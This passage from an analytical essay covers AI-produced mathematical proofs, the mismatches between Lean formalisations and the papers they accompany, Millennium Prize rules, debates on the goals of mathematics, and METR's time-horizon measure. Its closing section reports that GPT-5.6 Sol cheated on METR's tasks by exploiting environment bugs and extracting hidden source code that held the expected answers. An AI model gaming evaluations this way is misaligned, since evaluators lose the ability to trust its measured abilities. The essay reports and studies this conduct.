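| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Every smooth start leads to a smooth flow forever |
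| C | Unbounded | Allowed, if smooth | For some start and force, no smooth flow lasts forever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Allowed, if smooth | For some start and force, no smooth flow lasts forever |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

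The force makes blow-up easier to construct. A mathematician can choose a flow that blows up, put it into the equations and calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force blows up too, which Fefferman's conditions don't allow. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous but cancel almost exactly. For example, if the positive terms add up to 1,000,003 at some moment and the negative terms to −1,000,000, the force only has to supply the remaining 3.

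According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave different groups of agents (copies of the model that could run code and exchange messages) different versions of the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released a written paper and the Lean files.

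The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using the force. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had already used it to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on the force after hearing about their work. OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it.

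The four statements leave a gap, because A and C are not opposites. A fluid might blow up under some smooth force but never without one. Both statements would then be true, so a proof of C would not settle A. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the problem without the force, having assumed it made no difference. The article describes the problem as solved in its written form, but not as many experts imagine it. It isn't clear that the method can work without the force.

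Unlike Erdős, who left out his condition by accident, Fefferman allowed the force on purpose, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". It seems fair to credit the proof as an answer to the published question. But a search that can succeed by settling any one of four statements will tend to settle the easiest, and the behaviour of an unforced fluid is still unknown.

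### Two proofs of one theorem

The Lean files do not confirm the paper, although readers could easily have assumed that they did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, starting with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof of this that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had checked a proof of the theorem, but the proof they had supplied was still wrong.

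One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean files is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a function F, splits it into waves, and divides each wave by a number that depends on its frequency k. Some of these numbers are close to zero, so the result can be rougher than F. The paper claims to bound the first m derivatives of the result using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean files uses the first m + 5.

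The paper's figure comes from a short calculation. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave of frequency k by up to about |k|^m, and the division can add another factor of |k|. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the sizes of its waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4), which becomes 1/|k|³ after multiplying by both factors. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where the number of points at distance r from the centre is roughly proportional to r. The total therefore behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With one fewer derivative, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The Lean proof uses a ready-made bound that requires 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

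The Lean version is weaker because it needs more information about F to reach the same conclusion. The difference may be harmless, since F is smooth and all its derivatives are finite, but Lean has not checked the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on pressure, where the Lean files prove a different inequality by a different argument.

Such mismatches are a natural result of how AI systems write Lean proofs. The system revises its attempt until Lean accepts a proof of the main theorem. It gains nothing by following the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, following it would prevent Lean from accepting the proof. Lean's acceptance is therefore excellent evidence for the theorem but only a proxy for the correctness of the paper.

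Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one, and people are trying to learn from the other.

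### Can a program translate mathematics faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about ambiguity. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This statement makes sense only if n exists, even though it looks trivial.

If the equation is x + y = n, there is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A translator could still write the definition with Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark, even though the original definition gives n no value.

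A faithful translator would have to detect this and refuse to translate. By the theorem, no program can do so for every equation. The theorem builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no program can always tell whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Deciding whether some n leaves the equation without a solution is harder still. No program could always do it, even if it could look up whether any other program eventually stops, which is itself impossible to compute in general. Bastounis and colleagues show that detecting similar ambiguities can be harder than any given computational problem.

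The theorem covers every possible text, so it does not imply that translation will often fail on the texts mathematicians actually write. Human translators can't resolve every such case either. A cautious program could require a proof that n exists before using it, and report failure if it found none. It would reject some sound definitions, but it would have avoided the error with this one.

Formalisation has had mixed results in practice. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks. It claimed 56% of the target statements for one of them, but a Lean user who examined that formalisation could not find any accurate ones. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took a swarm of agents 11 days in the summer of 2026. By November Anthropic could do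 the same work in 30 hours.

Part of the difference is how much a person has to check. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and an expert can compare that with a few lines of Lean. A faithful formalisation of a textbook has to get the meaning of thousands of definitions and theorems right. Formalisations of this size seem to be improving, however. In November the company Axiom Math formalised a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry and the classification of finite simple groups, and independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied. Axiom said it had found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers on the classification, so formalisation can catch mistakes that human referees missed.

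### A committee that does not fully understand the proof

OpenAI's October result in physics concerns another Millennium Prize Problem. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

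It gave its 1,147-page written proof to five physicists, led by David Gross. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint, they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the code first and the manuscript later in November, after criticism of the secrecy.

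The committee focused on the meaning of the formal statement, which Lean can't check. That meaning is still in dispute. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a kind of existence that the prize problem explicitly excludes. The official description rules out "weak existence", in which a compactness argument shows that approximations to the theory have some limit, unless the solver also establishes the limit's important properties.

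Information about the limit is missing, as the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … illustrates. Because the sequence stays between 0 and 1, part of it must settle on some number, but this guarantee doesn't identify the number, and different parts settle on different ones. Woit says that OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable about its limit.

Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of the code. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit adds that the committee's assessments mainly check the code against OpenAI's own written claims. That is a narrower test than checking it against the prize problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, was more positive and called the proof a "very important milestone", but he guessed that a proof of the mass gap was far off.

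### The Clay Institute's winning condition

The Clay Institute had to decide what would count as solving problems that nobody knew how to solve. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out its answer. It may award a prize only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
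2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The solution has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.
4. The solution answers the questions in the official description.

The institute alone decides whether a solution meets the last two conditions, and it keeps its deliberations private. To judge acceptance, it may consider papers and conferences about the solution and prizes awarded for it. If it thinks a solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.

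Unlike checkmate, this winning condition relies on judgement at nearly every stage. For most of the seven problems, someone who finds a counterexample that merely exposes a flaw in the wording may receive a small prize instead of the million dollars. This rule does not apply to Navier–Stokes, for which a proof in either direction gets the standard evaluation. The official description includes statement C, so the institute would find it hard to reject the proof just because it uses a force.

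OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper itself, which did not start the two-year waiting period. If a suitable journal published it in June 2027, the institute could not consider it before June 2029. The European Mathematical Society was similarly careful in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), which said two days after the announcement that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Yang–Mills result could not win a prize even after two years, because a solution must be complete and this one lacks the mass gap.

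OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute may still award it, since it accepts no submissions and looks for solutions itself. It may also include researchers whose earlier insights were crucial to the solution. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would be obvious candidates.

The rules date from 2018 and do not mention proof assistants. A Lean proof can't replace publication or the two-year wait, but it might persuade experts that a solution is right, and the institute can then relax its requirements for the journal. A Lean proof also affects the third condition, acceptance by mathematicians. Before proof assistants, mathematicians were unlikely to accept a long proof unless specialists had followed it. They might now accept a theorem because Lean has checked it, even if no one has followed the argument. The rules require acceptance and examination, but they don't explicitly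 require anyone to understand the proof.

### Proofs that people can follow

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that such a result would be an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding the subject. An *intelligible* proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. In the past, a proof was usually both, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

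They think a real solution needs both, and they do not treat logical proof as less important. The mathematician William Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with great insight but incomplete proofs, and two critics warned in 1993 that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was intelligible but very hard to check, so he and others formalised it.

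On this view, OpenAI's Lean files supply a logical proof of the Navier–Stokes result, but it is not yet clear whether the paper supplies an intelligible one. Tao similarly regards a proof that nobody has explained as incomplete. The Clay Institute has said that a proof matters here because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

An answer without an explanation may still solve something. An engineer who only needs to know whether the equations can fail has what they wanted. Someone who was about to spend ten years trying to prove statement C no longer needs to.

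De Toffoli and Duede concede that the distinction between logical and intelligible proof may not separate people from machines for long, because future systems are likely to produce proofs that are both formally certified and fully intelligible. They argue that even then AI would not have "solved" mathematics as some say it has solved chess, because there is "no mathematical checkmate" and mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and teach.

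Some people are already trying to get explanations out of formal proofs. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had AI agents deriving written accounts from it. Lean can check the code, but physicists will have to read the accounts to find out whether they explain anything.

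## Terence Tao's attempt to write down the goal of problem solving

Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, so mathematicians have had to ask whether such a theorem is what they wanted. Terence Tao took up this question in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, he asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe it or like it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians want their research to achieve.

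Tao compares the present with the years from about 1900 to 1930. For centuries, mathematicians had used sets and proofs without saying exactly what these were. Then Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the informal theory of sets by considering the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Repairing the theory took a generation, but it gave mathematicians explicit rules of reasoning, which programs such as Lean can now apply. Tao hopes for a similar benefit if mathematicians write down their values.

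He knows of no official list of the goals of mathematics, so he offers a partial one:

- solving unsolved problems, both pure and applied
- developing new theories, structures and techniques
- understanding the world
- building and sustaining a community of mathematicians
- training young mathematicians and letting them guide the subject
- adding to a shared body of knowledge
- creating works of lasting beauty

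Tao observes that progress on any of these goals used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem might have to invent a technique. Other mathematicians adopted it, students learned it, somebody wrote a textbook, and the theory sometimes proved useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore pursue one or two of the goals as proxies for the rest, which they hardly needed to mention.

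### Why the goals came apart

Tao gives a technical and an economic reason why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law here. The technical reason is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which is why he calls it "ungrounded", and this makes it unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what people wanted to measure. The economic reason is that AI companies gain from achievements they can demonstrate and quote, and the traditional proxies of mathematics provide many of these.

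The technical reason fits answers that only have to please a reader. It fits a Lean-checked proof less well, because Lean checks the logic of each step. Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about subset sums was correct, and people usually complain that such results come without an explanation. Solving a problem can therefore fail to bring understanding even when the solution is genuine.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, explains that break better in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argues that people find theorems so hard to prove that they could make progress only by building new concepts and getting used to them. Solving a famous conjecture was therefore a kind of "cryptographic proof" that someone had a new idea, much as knowing a password shows that someone has access to an account. An AI system can now prove the theorem by another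 route.

This is causal Goodhart, as when a teacher drills a class in test technique. Suppose a mathematician would learn a great deal by spending three years on a problem. If a model solves it in three hours instead, the number of solved problems still rises by one, but nobody does that learning. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao made a similar point in March 2026, arguing that slow human proofs have valuable side effects, including expertise, new research directions and a record of instructive dead ends.

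Investors and companies have economic reasons to push so hard on this measure. Bessis at first couldn't see why investors were putting so much money into AI for pure mathematics, which is a tiny market. He concluded that they were investing in a story in which mathematics comes next after chess and Go. Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, adds in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that the public considers mathematics incredibly difficult, and that a company can give theorems away without losing profits.

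### Five versions of one goal

Tao then tries to state just the goal of problem solving, and revises the wording each time he finds a way to meet the stated goal that mathematicians wouldn't want.

1. *Solve as many unsolved problems as possible.* This rewards wrong solutions. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. *Verify the solutions too.* Proof assistants help with this, but a verified proof may be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI. Bloom's website of Erdős problems contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them no expert has volunteered to vouch, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to.
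3. *Communicate them so that mathematicians can understand them.* A proof can be correct and readable and still contribute nothing to its field, because nobody has absorbed it into their own work.
4. *Have the mathematical community digest and accept them.* Even a published and accepted result may remain in the form in which somebody first found it, which is seldom the best form for teaching it or applying it.
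5. *Incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field.* Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it to its neighbours.

Tao considers the work described in the fifth version the slowest and most valuable part of the process. This work also produced the textbooks and standard theories that AI companies use to train their models.

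The goal in the first three versions is "as many" solutions "as possible". Tao drops these words from the fourth and fifth without comment, so those versions no longer describe a quantity to maximise. They describe what should happen to a solution, but leave open which problems deserve one and how much a well-digested small result is worth compared with a half-digested large one. These gaps seem to justify the question mark in Tao's label for the fifth version, "final attempt?".

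The chain also shows where extra effort would help. Suppose AI systems produce 100 proofs a week, checkers confirm 80, experts can explain 10, referees have time for 5, and textbook authors can absorb 1. Doubling the number of proofs would make the queues longer without adding anything to the textbooks. Tao calls this the move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". According to Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, he said AI had solved about a dozen problems in his own field and he hadn't had time to read all the proofs.

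Bessis describes a case that lacked the last stage. In early 2026 the company Math Inc produced about 200,000 lines of Lean code formalizing Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which had earned her a Fields Medal. Contributors to Mathlib, the shared Lean library, had been working on the same theorems for years, and many reacted angrily. The company's code was correct but had no clear definitions or general lemmas that others could reuse. Rewriting it for the library would take skilled people a long time, and Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first.

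### Can a proof be too well written?

Tao thinks that even the communication of a proof can be optimised too far. In a human proof, the parts that the author found difficult usually keep traces of the difficulty, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. AI can remove them along with the typing errors, leaving "a text that is easy to read and hard to learn from".

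Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain. Tao covered it with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

The anecdote comes from a reader who succeeded, and we don't hear from those who gave up on Bourgain and changed subject. It also doesn't show that readers learn from the friction itself, since an author could write "this step took me a year, and here is why the obvious approach fails" in smooth prose. The AI texts that Tao describes dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new idea, and their problem may be a lack of information rather than too much polish.

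An experiment could separate the two. A lecturer could give one group of graduate students a rough human proof, a second a smooth AI version, and a third the smooth version with the difficult steps marked. All three groups would then try a new problem that needs the same method. If the third group did as well as the first, smoothness itself would be harmless. Students asked on the day would probably rate the smooth versions as more readable, whatever they had learned.

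### Could anyone game acceptance?

Tao writes that the fourth stage, community acceptance, "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools", because it depends on other people. He would let journals use AI to screen out papers with missing references or incoherent writing, but he wants to keep human referees.

This is nearly true by definition if acceptance means that other mathematicians have understood a result and chosen to build on it, because the authors can't do that for them. But a university or a prize committee can't observe acceptance directly. It relies on signs such as publication, citations, conferences and later papers, and authors can produce or buy most of these. Citation groups have already got their members onto editorial boards. The Clay Institute may count conferences about a solution as evidence of acceptance, and an AI company could easily pay for one.

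The number of follow-up papers is also becoming a poor sign of how many people have digested a result. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture said that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, then it can be reversed everywhere. Weinreich reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with substantial help from AI. In the past, so many papers would have meant that many people had digested the result.

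Authors can also exploit an automatic filter. Suppose a journal's filter wrongly passes 5% of bad papers, and an author has a model write 100 versions of one bad paper. If the filter's mistakes were independent, the probability that at least one version passes would be 99.4%. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, and an editor could limit submissions, but an author with a copy of the filter could test the versions privately and submit one that passes. If referees also rely on AI for their opinions, authors can optimise against that too. Weinreich thinks referees are heading towards relying on AI, because checking a flood of AI papers "sounds boring".

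Use is harder to fake when the users lose something if the result is bad. A mathematician who spends a year building on a confused idea has wasted the year. This protection fails when the users lose nothing, as may have happened with the much-cited paper on fractional derivatives, where people could publish more papers whether or not the definition was any good.

Tao's own rule for publication requires authors to be able to give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on the result. A talk with questions is harder to fake than a paper, but it takes time. One-hour talks on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would take more than nine 40-hour weeks. Weinreich notes that explaining a paper in full detail often takes an entire graduate course.

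### From Thurston to the medallists' declaration

Tao takes his account of success from William Thurston. In a 1994 essay, Thurston rejected the idea of a production quota for theorems and said that what counts is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) includes long extracts from the essay, among them two examples that involve computers.

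One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a massive computer calculation, which caused a controversy. Thurston thought that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few doubted that it was. His other example was beginners who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list.

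Thurston called formalising mathematics into machine-checked proofs very worthwhile, and he expected it to become part of a mathematician's normal working environment. He thought the profession's emphasis on credit for theorems did harm, because the people who prove them depend on what they learn from everyone else.

Bessis describes that emphasis as an "honour code" under which mathematicians get jobs only for proving theorems, and he offers his own career as evidence. He says his best work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. Once he had them, the main theorem was easy. He later used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his name. He calls the self who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

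Bessis thinks the code made sense, because theorems gave a contentious profession an objective way to judge careers and good problems help people find good concepts. He quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that you can't find the right ones "by pure thought". A mathematics professor who commented on the essay doubted that the code was so strict, and said that colleagues seemed to care more about what a person brought to their intellectual community.

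On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and say that AI companies' push to use problems as a benchmark is damaging the subject. They add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. The declaration acknowledges that AI could accelerate genuine study and does not call for a ban. About 8,000 people had signed it by late September. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign and published his reasons.

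Tao went further in an October lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0", where he said that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now actively harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not the destination.

More solutions could plausibly do harm, though so far the evidence is mostly testimony. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected features depends on a shared budget, and even when a model solves a problem without using a mathematician's time, three things are still limited: experts' time to read the solutions, unsolved problems of a suitable difficulty for students to learn on, and the chance to be first. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, reports Tao's view that the rush is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years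 of work.

Tao also sees a danger outside mathematics. In a version of the lecture at UCLA, described in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, he worried about people who have AI design power grids or drugs without understanding the model of the problem they give it. The AI might then find a solution that is perfect in the model but useless or dangerous in reality.

### A subject without checkmate

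De Toffoli and Duede reject the idea that mathematicians and machines are in a contest. Some people suggest that mathematicians should carry on for pleasure, as chess players did, which De Toffoli and Duede call an unnecessary retreat. The suggestion has some merit, because winning is seldom the real point of a game. But chess players and chess programs are playing the same game, whereas mathematicians, though they compete for jobs and prizes, have no equivalent of checkmate to aim for.

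They quote Jeremy Avigad, of Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that a driver isn't competing with the car to go faster. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because cars put coachmen out of work without racing them. If mathematics has no winning condition, nobody can finish it, but that doesn't mean people will make most of the progress from here.

Jacob Tsimerman wants his colleagues to face that prospect. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, he said that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". When the interviewer suggested that building theories might remain a human strength, he replied that people had said the same about doing mathematics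 at all, and then about research as opposed to contests.

A run of failed predictions is a reason to distrust the next one, but it doesn't show that AI will build good theories. Yu Deng, who received the medal at the same congress, expected AI to take over technical details while people supplied new ideas. He added that "we'll redefine what are technical details" as AI improved. He later signed the declaration. Tsimerman was not among the original 25 signatories.

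### Who is mathematics for?

András Juhász, of the University of Oxford, argues for welcoming the solutions in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts. He thinks the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery. Nobody, he argues, would accept cancer researchers refusing to use AI to find a cure within weeks because what mattered to them was the understanding they gained from running experiments. So if mathematicians want to keep AI away from certain problems, either the problems have no value to the public, which raises the question of why the public pays for them, or the mathematicians are blocking something valuable.

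Juhász's argument is strong against a ban on AI, which is its target. Weinreich wants mathematicians to stop using AI, but Tao and the medallists do not. The argument is weaker as an account of a solution's value. A drug cures patients who know nothing of chemistry, but a theorem in pure mathematics usually helps nobody until someone understands it. Bessis makes the same distinction. He would happily see $10 billion of computing spent on the equations of a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the solution for a century, but not on the Riemann hypothesis.

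Juhász also answers the point about lighthouses. He says that if reaching a goal is harmful, one has to wonder how important the goal was, and that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions. Historically they have, though the people who asked the deeper questions had generally learned something from solving the earlier problems.

In the first of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it fills thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. It may likewise "take a village" to understand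 what an AI system produces.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants every proof to be one that a single person can understand in full. But the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups wrote the proof themselves, so at least one person understood each part when it was finished. With an AI proof, there may be parts that no one understands at first. OpenAI seems to accept that work remains, since it calls its own manuscripts raw data.

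Weinreich criticizes Tao from the opposite direction. Tao wants to move prestige from the people who find proofs to those who digest them, and he published a digestion of the Jacobian counterexample as a demonstration. Tao disclosed that it reported explanations he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a well-known trick in which a beginner plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The beginner is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, without understanding either game.

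The comparison is unfair to Tao, who could presumably have answered questions about what he wrote, but it shows a weakness in any plan to reward digestion. A written explanation used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, for the same reason that a proof was, but AI can make both unreliable as evidence.

### Clarification or retreat?

Juhász observes that most mathematicians seemed to value problem solving very highly, and that people began calling problems "just proxies" once AI had overtaken humans at some of them. Bessis, who makes this claim himself, admits that it looks like an excuse. In 2014 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg predicted this response. If machines took over much of what counts as research, he wrote in a passage that Understanding AI quotes, "We'll reclassify that research as computation."

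The goal was not invented in 2026, which is a partial defence against the suspicion that mathematicians adopted it because computers threatened their position. Thurston wrote his essay more than thirty years ago, when computers posed no such threat, and in 2010 he told an anxious student online that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Tao refers back to his own 2007 article on how the different qualities of good mathematics go together.

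But a profession's goals also show in what it rewards. Hardy wrote that explaining other people's work is for "second-rate minds", and hiring committees have generally behaved as if they agreed. The organisers of an October 2026 summit at Harvard say that theorem production has been the principal measure of achievement for decades. Thurston's view is therefore an old opinion that has only recently become policy. The policy is a clarification for those who held the view all along, but it is not yet clear whether it is one for departments that counted theorems until last year.

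Two kinds of evidence would help to decide. The first is whether mathematicians will say in advance what an AI system would have to do to meet the restated goal, and then keep to it. Tao's fifth version of the goal lets them do this. If universities in 2030 taught a course based on an AI system's theory because their staff found the theory the best way to think about the subject, the system would have met the goal. If mathematicians then said the theory didn't count because no person had thought of it, they would be retreating from that goal.

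Bessis proposes a ten-level scale of mathematical intelligence, on which a perfect score on First Proof might earn a headline about "level 3". The scale would have the advantage of committing people beforehand, but he would like its top levels to be open-ended or to look out of reach. Although mathematics may well be inexhaustible, a scale designed so that no machine can complete it will not persuade anyone who already suspects an excuse.

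The other kind of evidence is whether mathematicians apply the new standard to each other, even when doing so is against their own interests. If understanding is the goal, someone who proves a famous conjecture in a way nobody can follow should get less credit than before, and someone who makes an old theory clear should sometimes get the job instead. If mathematicians used the standard to discount AI proofs but kept rewarding each other as before, they would seem to be protecting themselves.

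### Changing what earns credit

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, came out of a workshop in the Netherlands the year before. It makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. Tao quotes several about credit. Authors should disclose the tools they used, actively try to find and credit earlier ideas, and say so if they can't trace them. Credit and responsibility should stay with people, never an automated system.

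These rules tell authors how to behave, but the first person to prove something still gets most of the credit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further, recommending that the profession stop placing the highest value on the first proof of a result, particularly when someone could get the argument from an AI tool with little work. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry attended the Harvard meeting on 22 and 23 October.

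| | Customary practice | Harvard proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main achievement | Being first to prove a theorem | Whatever increases human understanding, including new questions, exposition and work on formal libraries |
| Explaining a verified AI proof | Little credit | Credit as a contribution to knowledge |
| A human proof or partial result that AI overlaps | Loses its value if someone else was first | Credit for the expertise it took |
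| Which source to cite | The original one | The one that will help the reader most |
| Job applications | Papers, letters and a research plan | Also explanatory videos or statements about communication |

If mathematicians follow the citation rule and cite the clearest account of a theorem, a good expositor will collect citations that used to go to the discoverer. Universities that count citations will then reward exposition without changing their procedures. The rule also gives people a reason to write explanations of famous theorems just to raise their citation counts.

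Some of the new evidence would be easy to fake. A language model can write a statement about communication in seconds, and an applicant can read out a script in a video. Live questioning is a better test. Tao and others want stronger oral examinations for doctoral students, and Weinreich proposes basing authorship on understanding. Anyone who could demonstrate an author's command of a paper would be entitled to claim co-ownership of it, even years after publication, and journals would run the tests. The Harvard report also says that authors who haven't clearly divided up their roles should collectively understand their paper in detail, even if Lean or an AI has checked it.

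All of this takes up experts' time, which is already short. According to the report, its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on staff but are needed to support students and younger colleagues.

One of the report's suggestions, that departments might for now accept research statements that don't mention future plans, could work against the others. It is presumably meant to protect applicants, since some mathematicians have begun to keep unfinished ideas to themselves for fear that a colleague with an AI system will complete them first. But a research plan is one of the few places where young mathematicians can show which problems they would choose and why. Without one, a hiring committee will have to rely more on what the applicant has already proved.

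## Single numbers for general ability: time horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and definitions of AGI

Mathematicians haven't agreed on how to score work in their own subject. A single number for an AI system's general ability has to cover far more than mathematics, and whoever calculates it must first decide what counts as success and how much help the system may have.

### How METR turns tasks into hours

METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, expresses their ability as a length of time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR times skilled people on the tasks where it can and estimates the rest. It records how often a model succeeds at each task and fits a curve to the results. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50%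 success rate.

The curve has the same S-shape as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Someone who needs a system to work four times out of five would say that the same model has a horizon of one hour.

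eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. The tasks all involve software and have results that METR can score, so we can infer little from the horizon about how a model would handle a four-hour negotiation, or whether it would have chosen a task worth doing.

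### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
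|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

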